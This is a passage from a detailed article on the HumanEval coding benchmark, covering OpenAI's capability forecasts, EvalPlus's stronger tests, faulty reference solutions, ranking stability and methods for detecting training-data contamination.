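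OpenAI published the curve for the third-easiest bucket, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that the predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI did not explain the miss, but the law leaves little room for error on easy problems. A forecast pass rate of 99% corresponds to a value of 0.01. If a bucket holds 25 problems and one stays at 80% because its description is ambiguous, it alone adds 0.009 and nearly doubles the value. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that ambiguous or mislabelled items can make a perfect score unattainable, and they offer a version of their own law with a lower maximum score.

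The forecast was a real success, since OpenAI committed to it in advance and extrapolated a long way. But it was narrower than a forecast of GPT-4's coding ability. OpenAI predicted averages for groups of problems, not which problems GPT-4 would solve, and it reported no advance prediction of the overall score of 67.0%. It noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, and it could only hypothesize that the law also holds for the 15 hardest problems.

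OpenAI wrote that "accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety", and that knowing roughly what a model will be able to do can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. A developer that expects a dangerous ability can prepare tests and safeguards before the model exists, or decide not to train it. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for more abilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

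The missing 15 problems are a serious limitation for this purpose, because the method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, and a safety team would most want to foresee the abilities that appear only in large models. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which performance had worsened as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

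Krajewski and colleagues at Apple later tested similar laws on the overall HumanEval score, which OpenAI had not tried to forecast. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the pass@1 of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used to fit the laws. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues extrapolated further in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). They tested the open Pythia models on mathematics problems and forecast the largest model's results from those of models trained with less compute. For pass@1, the forecasts became reliable only once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the largest model's compute. OpenAI had succeeded with a factor of 1,000, but it had designed its training methods to scale predictably and had sorted the problems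 by difficulty first. Its success therefore doesn't show that other developers could forecast as far ahead.

### GPT-4 on harder programming problems

If HumanEval measured coding ability in general, a model that solved two thirds of it should have been a fairly capable programmer. OpenAI's own results were much less flattering on Codeforces contests and on problems from LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions:

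| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

GPT-4 was a weak competitive programmer, but its Codeforces rating, which was below the 5th percentile of the site's users, somewhat exaggerates the weakness because of how OpenAI calculated it. OpenAI tested the model on ten recent contests of about six problems each, with ten attempts per problem, and simulated each contest 100 times. For each simulation, it calculated the rating a contestant would settle at by repeating that performance forever, then averaged the results. GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulations, and each of those counted as a rating of 0. Since the overall average was just under 400, the other half must have averaged nearly 800. GPT-4's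 best single contest gave a rating of about 1,300.

The LeetCode results need no such adjustment. GPT-4 solved 76% of the easy problems, 26% of the medium ones and 7% of the hard ones, so its HumanEval score falls between its easy and medium results. The gap between HumanEval and the contest problems may be wider than the table shows. For LeetCode and Codeforces, OpenAI tested the version trained to follow instructions, and the 88.4% that Liu and colleagues measured suggests that this version would have scored higher on HumanEval.

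GPT-4 still beat GPT-3.5 on every line of the table. HumanEval ranked the two models correctly, but their scores on it were a poor guide to how they would do on harder problems.

### How HumanEval moves with other benchmarks

The ranking can be tested more broadly by checking whether models that do well on HumanEval also do well on other benchmarks. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. HumanEval was the only programming benchmark, and the others covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, truthfulness and several human languages. They used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores from which the original ones can be approximately reconstructed.

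One underlying score accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among models, and three together accounted for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as general capability. The second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. HumanEval scores largely rose and fell with scores on the other benchmarks, but they also provided some information that the others did not. The 80% figure describes all eight benchmarks together, not HumanEval's own correlation with the other seven.

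Ruan and colleagues also used these underlying scores to predict how well models would do as agents. For two collections of agent tasks, they fitted their formula to the weaker models and predicted the results of the strongest. The predictions were accurate, and HumanEval had a large weight in both. This is some evidence that results on short Python problems helped predict performance on more complex work. However, the predictions were tested on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and GPT-4 alone for the other. They also caution that their method does not account for contamination, which could raise a model's HumanEval score without improving its work as an agent.

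*TestGenEval* (2024) measures how well models write unit tests for real software projects. Its scores correlated more strongly with HumanEval than with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or TestEval, another benchmark for writing tests. Some models, including GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, did better on HumanEval than the general pattern would suggest.

A low correlation is harder to interpret. *SwiftEval* (2025), which introduces a Swift programming benchmark, reports a correlation of only 0.30 between a model's size and its HumanEval score, compared with 0.50 on the Swift problems. The paper treats the weaker correlation as a sign that models had memorized HumanEval. But size was a poor guide to HumanEval scores from the start, when a small Codex model matched GPT-J. In 2023, the 7-billion-parameter Python version of Meta's Code Llama beat the company's general-purpose 70-billion-parameter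 Llama 2. Extra training on code can help a small model match or beat a larger one even if none of that code contains the answers.

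## 2023: more tests, lower scores

HumanEval can only measure correctness if its tests reject wrong programs, and Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that they often didn't. Their main example is problem 58, which asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, wrote a program that finds the common elements, sorts them and then ends with this line:

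```python
return list(set(common_elems))
```

The line turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, apparently to remove repeats, although none are left by then. A Python set has no guaranteed order, so this conversion can undo the sorting.

The program passed every HumanEval test by luck. Python's standard implementation keeps a small set in a table with eight slots and normally puts a small positive integer in the slot that matches its remainder after division by 8. The correct answers in the tests that Liu and colleagues show are an empty list, `[2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`. Numbers below 8 come out of the table in increasing order, so the mistake has no effect. When both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, the 8 goes into the first slot and the program returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

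Researchers had found such errors before. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's system for programming contests, includes a manual check of 50 HumanEval problems that one of its smaller models had solved within 200 attempts. The researchers read one passing program for each problem and judged 30% of the programs wrong. That figure probably overstates the effect on pass@1, because a problem solved once in 200 attempts counts as much as one solved every time. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) later reported 19 programs from six models that were wrong but passed all the tests. One, from GPT-3.5, returned an empty string for the number 0 instead of "0".

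### How EvalPlus generates tests

Reading programs by hand is slow, so Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that generates tests automatically, and used it to extend HumanEval into HumanEval+. EvalPlus gets test inputs from ChatGPT and by making small random changes to existing inputs. It then runs a reference solution to get the expected outputs.

For each problem, ChatGPT received the reference solution, a few existing inputs and an instruction, such as a request for difficult corner cases. Three such prompts yielded about 30 starting inputs, or seeds. A language model helped because some problems need inputs with a special structure, such as palindromes, which random generation would rarely produce. But ChatGPT was too slow and expensive to write all the tests.

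EvalPlus therefore spends up to an hour per problem changing the seeds, and then changing the results, until it has about 1,000 more inputs. The changes depend on the type of data. EvalPlus raises or lowers a number by 1, and removes or repeats part of a string. In a list, it removes, repeats or adds an element, or changes one by the same rules. It also collects values that appear in the inputs and reuses them elsewhere.

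A single change of this kind can expose the mistake in problem 58. One of HumanEval's tests uses the lists `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`. Adding an 8 to the second list makes the common elements 2, 3 and 8, but ChatGPT's program returns them unsorted, as `[8, 2, 3]`.

Some of the new inputs are invalid. If a function is meant for positive numbers and a test gives it −3, two correct programs may behave differently, and one of them would fail the comparison. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues wrote preconditions, which they call contracts, for 83 of the 164 problems. EvalPlus discards any input that violates a contract such as `assert n > 0`.

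EvalPlus then runs the reference solution and the model's program on each remaining input. The outputs must match exactly, apart from small rounding differences in decimal numbers. The program must also finish each test within 0.2 seconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer, so a correct but slow program can fail. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues give slow recursive programs for Fibonacci-like sequences as one reason scores fell, although the description they show for one of these problems is only "Return n-th Fibonacci number", with no time limit.

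HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, with a median of 982.5 and a range from 12 to 1,100. The average is about 80 times the 9.6 that Liu and colleagues counted in HumanEval. Their count is higher than the 7.7 in the original HumanEval paper, probably because four problems check programs on at least 100 random inputs in a loop. Without those four, their average is 7.3.

Running hundreds of tests on every program takes time, so they also made a small version with 16.1 tests per problem. They chose its tests by greedy set cover. This method starts with a list of things the tests should detect, repeatedly adds the test that detects the most remaining items, and stops when the list is empty. Liu and colleagues tried three such lists:

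- the branches of the reference solution, meaning the alternative paths that a run can take through its code;
- artificial bugs in the reference solution, such as `<` in place of `≤`;
- wrong programs that other models had written.

GPT-4's score shows how much each list helped. Every row includes the original tests:

| Tests | Average number per problem | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
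| Chosen to cover branches | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Chosen to detect artificial bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Chosen to detect other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Chosen for all three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Programmers often use branch coverage to judge whether they have tested enough, but tests chosen that way caught few of the mistakes here. Tests can exercise every branch of the reference solution and still miss an error in code that the reference doesn't contain, such as the faulty conversion in problem 58. Choosing tests that caught other models' mistakes worked much better, presumably because different models tend to make the same ones.

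### How far the scores fell

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost every score fell. These are some of the results with one program per problem at temperature 0:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama, 34 billion | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| Code Llama, 34 billion | 51.8% | 42.7% |
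| StarCoder, 15 billion | 34.1% | 29.3% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 7.9% | 6.7% |

GPT-4's scores correspond to 145 problems solved on HumanEval and 125 on HumanEval+. Of the 145 programs that passed HumanEval's tests, 20 were wrong or too slow.

When Liu and colleagues sampled many programs per problem, the extra tests lowered models' scores by as much as 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100, relative to the original scores. A high pass@100 could stay high if a model's hundred programs usually included a correct one. ChatGPT's pass@100 fell only from 94.0% to 91.1%, while GPT-Neo's fell from 20.7% to 16.8%.

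The share of programs that passed fell on 156 of the 164 problems, so the effect was not limited to a few badly tested ones. The extra tests still catch mistakes by much newer models. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, on 24 of the problems with EvalPlus's tests, and 3% to 12% of their first attempts failed. Most of the errors were ordinary slips in logic, such as a loop that stopped one number too early.

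### Faulty reference solutions and tests

Generating expected outputs from a reference solution works only if that solution is correct. Liu and colleagues wrote new solutions for all 164 problems, compared them with the originals, and found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

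Problem 124 asks whether a piece of text is a valid date in month-day-year format. The original solution rejects a date if this condition is true:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

The author meant the condition to apply only to the four months with 30 days. But in Python `and` takes precedence over `or`, so the condition is true if the month has 30 days and the day is below 1, or if the day is above 30 in any month. The function therefore rejects every date on the 31st, including 31 December 1999. A pair of brackets would have fixed the bug, which none of HumanEval's tests revealed.

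This mistake had little effect on HumanEval scores, because most of the tests contain fixed expected outputs and grading does not use the reference solution. But if EvalPlus had taken the expected outputs for HumanEval+ from the old solution, correct programs would have failed every test with a valid date on the 31st.

Some problem descriptions are wrong too. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, point to problem 47, whose docstring gives the median of `[-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]` as 15 when it is 8. Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fault in our Stars*, examined a random sample of 132 HumanEval descriptions and found wrong examples in two (1.5%). Another 17.4% had spelling or grammatical errors. Correcting the descriptions had no consistent effect on models' scores, so these flaws probably matter much less than the weak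 tests.

Koohestani and colleagues also found that versions of HumanEval in other programming languages still contained the original mistakes. They made a corrected version, HumanEvalNext, on which the average pass@1 of ten models was 31.2% lower than on HumanEval and 19.9% lower than on HumanEval+. They also made the problems harder, so the drop cannot be attributed to the corrections alone.

MBPP, the other popular set of short Python problems, has some tests that are wrong. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, give the example of a problem that asks whether all the dictionaries (tables of keys and values) in a list are empty. One test uses the list `[{1,2}, {}, {}]`, whose first element is a set, not a dictionary. Lozhkov and colleagues say this test is wrong and fails every correct solution. They also call the problem's tests weak, because a program can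 pass them and still, by their reading, give the wrong answer for `[{}, {}, [1]]`. A contract that required every element to be a dictionary would have excluded both inputs.

HumanEval+ had errors of its own. The EvalPlus release notes list several rounds of corrections to contracts, inputs and reference solutions, and problem 32 appears in three of them. In April 2024, the developers removed 21 broken problems from MBPP+, their extended version of MBPP, and expected this to raise scores by about four percentage points.

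### Whether the rankings changed

Lower scores matter less for comparing models if all the scores fall by similar amounts, but Liu and colleagues reported that some rankings changed. Two open models built on Meta's Code Llama moved ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval+. Phind-CodeLlama went from three problems behind ChatGPT on HumanEval to six ahead on HumanEval+, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama went from a tie to a lead of two.

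These reversals appear only when each model is scored on one program per problem, generated at temperature 0. When many programs are sampled, the three models rank in the same order on both versions. Phind-CodeLlama comes first with a pass@1 of 71.6% on HumanEval and 67.0% on HumanEval+, followed by ChatGPT with 69.4% and 62.5%, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama with 61.6% and 54.5%. Two other reversals that Liu and colleagues report between smaller models also disappear with sampling. EvalPlus's public leaderboard ranks models by the single program at temperature 0, so small differences in rank there deserve little weight.

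The gaps are also too small to be statistically significant. *Eval-Arena*, a project that compares thousands of pairs of models, found no significant difference smaller than 4.9 percentage points on HumanEval or 6.7 on HumanEval+. Phind-CodeLlama led ChatGPT by 3.7 points on HumanEval+. The extra tests make the grading of each program more reliable, but there are still only 164 problems. HumanEval+ has a lower signal-to-noise ratio than HumanEval (0.50 against 1.12) on *Eval-Arena*'s measure of how clearly a benchmark shows the effect of doubling a model's size.

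Lozhkov and colleagues tested 13 models on both versions of HumanEval, and their results support the view that most rankings stayed the same. The top six models kept their order, and only two pairs of weaker models swapped places. HumanEval's weak tests had little effect on comparisons between models with clearly different scores, but they made the scores much less reliable as a measure of what share of the problems a model could solve.

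Rankings on other benchmarks can be less stable. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a similar strengthening of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in real software projects. It reports a Spearman correlation of 0.79 between the old and new rankings of 30 agents, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. That corresponds to a typical shift of five or six places. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, gave a correlation of 0.98, so how stable a ranking appears also depends on how demanding the new tests are.

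Weak tests cause a different problem when a model can keep trying until a program passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem with models of varying strength. They kept the programs that passed the original tests and ran them on HumanEval+. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong.

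This limits what a weak model can achieve by trying again. If 80% of its passing programs are correct, the program it finally submits will be correct at most 80% of the time, however many attempts it makes. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will still beat it. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Using HumanEval's tests for both selection and grading, as pass@k does, would have hidden this gap.

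### What more tests cannot catch

Extra tests catch more wrong programs, but not all of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests to 257 programming problems, and the average share of wrong programs that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. In AlphaCode's initial set of contest problems, 62% of the accepted programs the researchers checked were wrong. They added tests by changing existing inputs and dropped problems with too few tests, which cut the share to 4%.

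The inputs that EvalPlus generates also tend to resemble the ones it starts from, because it changes numbers by only 1 at a time. A thousand such inputs could easily miss a version of `incr_list` that fails only on numbers above a million, unless ChatGPT's seed inputs included a large number. More tests do not resolve ambiguous descriptions either. If a docstring has two reasonable readings, the expected output is whatever the reference solution returns, and a program that follows the other reading fails.

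Liu and colleagues wrote that they would ideally "formally verify the correctness of LLM-provided solutions for any input". They considered a general verifier out of reach, and suggested combining EvalPlus with tools such as Dafny in future work. Stroebl and colleagues contrast unit tests with proof checkers, which do not accept invalid proofs. A proof checker may fail to confirm a correct solution, but a model can then try again without the risk that a wrong one is accepted. That guarantee depends on the quality of the specification, and researchers later had to strengthen VERINA, a benchmark of verified code, much as Liu and colleagues had strengthened HumanEval.

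## 2023 to 2026: HumanEval in the training data

Tests, however thorough, can't show whether a model worked out a correct program or remembered it. OpenAI published HumanEval's problems, reference solutions and tests online in July 2021, and most language models since then have been trained on large amounts of text and code from the web. Some researchers attribute the rise in HumanEval scores largely to memorization, while others think it reflects real ability and that exposure to the problems inflates the scores only a little.

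### How the problems reach training data

HumanEval enters training data most simply when developers collect code from GitHub and pick up copies of the benchmark's files. The same problems also appear in other forms in blog posts, teaching materials, solution write-ups and datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists these routes and a deliberate one, in which developers train on benchmark items to raise their place on a leaderboard.

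HumanEval problems can also reach a model through training data that another model wrote. CodeAlpaca is a training set of 20,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model wrote. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that it contains reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems, or 12.8% of the benchmark. One is `sum_to_n`, which adds the numbers from 1 to *n*. HumanEval's reference solution is `return sum(range(n + 1))`, and CodeAlpaca's version, `sum_all_nums`, does the same thing with a loop.

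The OpenAI model may have learned this exercise from HumanEval or from any beginners' course that sets it. A model trained on CodeAlpaca has practised the problem either way, so the source makes no difference to its score. But contamination is hard to define, because many HumanEval problems are such ordinary exercises that people keep reinventing them.

### Searching for shared text

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings that also occur in the test. A typical search flags a test item if it shares a 13-gram, a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens, with the training data. OpenAI ran such a search for GPT-3, before HumanEval existed. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the search flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed when OpenAI removed the flagged items. OpenAI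 concluded that either the search had flagged too many items or contamination had little effect.

To check whether HumanEval problems were in GPT-4's training data, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each problem, picked three random stretches of 50 characters, and flagged the problem if any of them appeared in the data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* puts the flagged share of HumanEval at 25%. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the whole set and 65.58% on the unflagged problems, which implies it solved about 71% of the flagged ones. Only about 41 problems were flagged, so the six-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance.

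OpenAI acknowledged that this search can miss a copy if its wording has changed slightly. The search also compared only the questions, so a match doesn't show that GPT-4 had seen a solution.

Yang and colleagues tested how much a change in wording can hide. They had a language model rewrite the HumanEval problems and solutions with different names, coding styles and implementations, and repeat the attempt whenever a contamination search still recognized the result. They also translated the problems into other programming languages. Then they trained two versions of Code Llama on the results and tested them on the original HumanEval:

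| Extra training data | Code Llama, 7 billion parameters | Code Llama, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval, reworded in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| HumanEval, translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| HumanEval, translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |

The larger model scored higher than the 67.0% OpenAI reported for GPT-4, and a search for shared 10-grams found none of the reworded problems. Yang and colleagues deliberately trained on the whole test set, so this is an extreme case. A few reworded problems among billions of other documents would presumably raise scores much less. Training in C also raised scores in Python, which is another reason to doubt Cassano and colleagues' conclusion that remembered Python solutions made little difference in other languages.

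### Searching for shared meaning

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can therefore search the training data for items whose embeddings are close to a test problem's, even if the wording differs. The threshold for closeness is hard to set, because a strict one misses reworded copies and a loose one flags unrelated problems on the same subject.

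Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 200 pairs of programs. Half the pairs matched a HumanEval problem with its reworded version, and the other half were random. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a method flags all the true pairs and nothing else, and 0 if it flags none of them. Embeddings scored between 0.90 and 0.94 on problems reworded in Python, but only 0.44 to 0.79 on translations into C and JavaScript. Combining embeddings with GPT-4 gave the best results, at least 0.97 in each language. The combined method uses embeddings to find the training items closest to each problem, then uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them is the same problem.

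The researchers used this method to find 18.9% of HumanEval in a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a public collection of code, and 8.5% in a 16-gigabyte sample of RedPajama, a public training set. The method still misses any copy that the embeddings don't select. Outsiders also can't use it, or any other search of training data, when a developer keeps the data private.

### Whether copies raise scores

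A copy of HumanEval in the training data does not necessarily raise a model's score. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched for HumanEval's reference solutions in The Stack and in the Pile, a public collection of text and code. They then looked at how models trained on these collections did on the problems whose solutions they found.

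They slid a window the length of the reference solution through the code one character at a time and measured how many edits would turn one text into the other. For the 500 closest matches, they also ran Dolos, a tool that teachers use to detect plagiarism. Dolos compares the structure of two programs and ignores variable names, so renaming the variables doesn't hide a copy. They counted a solution as seen if either comparison gave a perfect score. By this measure, the Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and The Stack 18.9%, although the makers of The Stack had already tried to remove HumanEval by string matching.

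| Model | Training data | All problems | Solution seen | Solution not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, 15.5 billion parameters | The Stack | 30.5% | 64.5% | 22.6% |
| CodeGen-NL, 16 billion | The Pile | 14.6% | 60.0% | 8.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | The Pile | 9.8% | about 50% | 4.2% |

The gaps are large, but short, easy programs are more likely to appear in a big collection of code, and models are also more likely to solve them without having seen a solution. The HumanEval results can't separate the effect of having seen a solution from the effect of the problem being easy, because 16 of the 20 problems with solutions in the Pile also had solutions in The Stack, so all three models had seen solutions to mostly the same problems.

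MBPP allows a cleaner comparison. Riddell and colleagues tested 500 MBPP problems and found solutions to 104 of them in the Stack, StarCoderBase's training set. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of those 104 and 33.8% of the rest. The 104 were probably not easier, since CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of all 500. CodeGen-NL was trained on the Pile, which contained solutions to only two of the 104. Exposure therefore seems to have helped StarCoderBase a great deal on these problems. Its overall MBPP score was 41.6%, about eight points above its score on the unseen ones.

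Some of the matches are false. One MBPP problem is to count the positive numbers in a list. Dolos gave a perfect score to a program that counts the numbers less than or equal to zero, because it has the same structure as the solution. True matches don't always help a model. StarCoderBase failed to write a function that returns the closest smaller number than *n*, although programs similar to the solution, `return N - 1`, occurred ten or more times in its training data. That line is so common that a model is unlikely to connect it with that particular problem.

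Other experiments support the idea that a solution helps mainly when it appears together with its problem. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared code from the training data of the LLaMA and StarCoder models with altered versions that were not in that data. Training on only the description, only the code, or both in separate places had no significant effect, but training on a description paired with its code raised code-generation scores by 5.6% to 21.8%. These scores measure how closely a program resembles the reference, not whether it works. If the result also holds for working programs, OpenAI's search for questions and Riddell and colleagues' search for solutions each covered only one part of the pair that matters. Copies of HumanEval contain both parts, with each description directly above its solution.

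The effect may also grow with model size. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports substantial contamination of HumanEval in the Pile and in the training data of Meta's first LLaMA models. On most benchmarks, the larger LLaMA models gained more than the smaller ones from the same amount of contamination.

### Models that write out the test

Researchers without access to a model's training data can check whether the model reproduces the test. They commonly give it the first half of a problem and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Yang and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a model may guess the second half of a predictable problem, and a model trained on reworded copies would not reproduce the original.

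In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues ruled out guessing from a partial text. They tested four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model three solved problems as examples and one HumanEval problem to solve, then let it keep writing after it had finished. They counted another problem as leaked only if the model wrote out that problem's complete description and reference solution, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters.

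After solving problem 66, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order. It even reproduced a spelling mistake from the original, "examble". In the table, the last column shows each model's score if every leaked problem counts as wrong:

| Base model | Problems leaked | HumanEval score | Score with leaked problems marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% |
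| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% |

The ERNIE and MiMo results would be very hard to explain without copies of HumanEval in the training data. The copies probably came from the original dataset rather than HumanEval+, which has the same descriptions but new reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ descriptions but only 6.1% of the solutions.

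The last column gives a model no credit for any problem it reproduced, which leaves ERNIE with 3.7%. This isn't an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it also remembers. A low leakage figure can also miss some contamination, since a model can remember a problem without writing it out, and this method doesn't detect reworded copies.

### Problems from before and after the cutoff

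A model's training data end at its training cutoff, so they can't include problems first published later. If a model does much better on problems from before its cutoff than on equally hard ones from after it, contamination is the likely reason. In March 2023, Horace He made this comparison informally with GPT-4 on the easiest Codeforces problems. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

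Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger version in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They collected about 8,100 Codeforces problems, 1,378 of them from after the September 2021 cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub. They then estimated how this count related to the share of a problem's tests that a model's program passed, accounting for the problem's difficulty.

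Before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on problems with more mentions on GitHub. Its odds of passing a test rose by 4.5% with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of mentions. After the cutoff, the relationship disappeared. If popular problems were just clearer or easier, they should have stayed easier after the cutoff. The researchers also tested the models on Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that are solved by writing programs. There, GPT-4's odds rose by 47.8% per unit before the cutoff, and neither model solved any of the roughly 70 later puzzles.

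Roberts and colleagues caution that something else may have changed over the same period. The effect they found on Codeforces is also modest. Both before and after the cutoff, GPT-4's success depended far more on a problem's difficulty than on its presence on GitHub, which is hard to explain if the model was only retrieving answers.

This method can't show how much contamination affects HumanEval scores, because OpenAI published all 164 problems at once. For any model, the problems are either all older than its cutoff or all newer.

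LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns the method into a benchmark. It collects problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records their dates, so evaluators can test a model only on problems from after its training cutoff. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek coding model's scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards, a period that began shortly before the model's release. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped on problems from after its cutoff in late 2023. Because the drops came at different times for different models, harder problems in the later months can't fully explain them.

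The LiveCodeBench paper compared models' scores on LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+. The strongest commercial models did well on both, but some open models with extra training on programming exercises did well on HumanEval+ and much worse on LiveCodeBench. For those open models, a high score on short Python problems was a poor predictor of how well they solved new ones.

Musawi and Lu (2025) raise two objections to dated benchmarks in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. Outsiders can't verify that a developer stopped adding data at the stated cutoff, and keeping new problems at the same difficulty as old ones is hard. A dated benchmark also needs a constant supply of new problems. LiveCodeBench's sixth release has 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. A model from late 2026 may have seen all of them, so unless evaluators add newer problems, LiveCodeBench offers little more protection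 against contamination than HumanEval does.

### Rewritten problems

Another way to test for memorization is to make small changes to the problems, which a model should handle if it can work out the solutions. If it has memorized them instead, it may give the old answer to the changed problem.

Xia, Deng and Zhang applied this to HumanEval in 2024 with EvoEval, a set of 828 problems that GPT-4 helped to create from the originals. Some restate the original problem in more or fewer words. Others make a subtle change to the task, add requirements, combine two problems or supply helper functions. The 51 models they tested scored on average 39.4% lower than on HumanEval in relative terms, and some rankings changed considerably.

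Memorization can explain only part of this drop, because many of the new problems are harder. HumanEvalNext, the corrected version by Koohestani and colleagues, has the same weakness. A drop is informative only when the new problems are about as hard as the originals, and nobody can be sure that they are. The method can also miss broad contamination, because a model may have trained on so many variants of a problem that it passes the rewritten version too.

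Researchers now use the same approach with agents. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of software projects. Qin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the modified ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. As with EvoEval, the modified tasks may be somewhat harder, but both models still completed most of them.

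### Training on similar problems

Training on problems that merely resemble the test can also raise a model's score. In June 2023, *Textbooks Are All You Need*, by Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, introduced phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that scored 50.6% on HumanEval. StarCoder, which is about twelve times larger, scored 41.5%. Phi-1 had scored 29% before a final round of training on about 880,000 short Python exercises, which GPT-3.5 had written and which had the same form as HumanEval problems. Some researchers suspected that phi-1 had in effect been trained on the test.

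Gunasekar and colleagues tried to rule this out. A search for shared 13-grams produced four matches, all false positives. They then used embeddings and comparisons of program structure to find exercises that resembled HumanEval problems, removed them, and trained the model again. With more than 40% of the exercises removed, the retrained model scored 45.1%, still above StarCoder.

The detailed results give some support to each side. Under the researchers' narrowest definition of similarity, 71 of the HumanEval problems had a close match among the exercises. The original phi-1 solved 81.7% of these and 26.9% of the other 93. After the researchers removed the matching exercises and retrained, the model still solved 74.6% of the 71, so most of the gap came from those problems being easier. But the original phi-1's lead over StarCoder came entirely from the 71 problems that resembled its exercises.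 On the other 93, it did slightly worse than StarCoder, which solved 29.0%.

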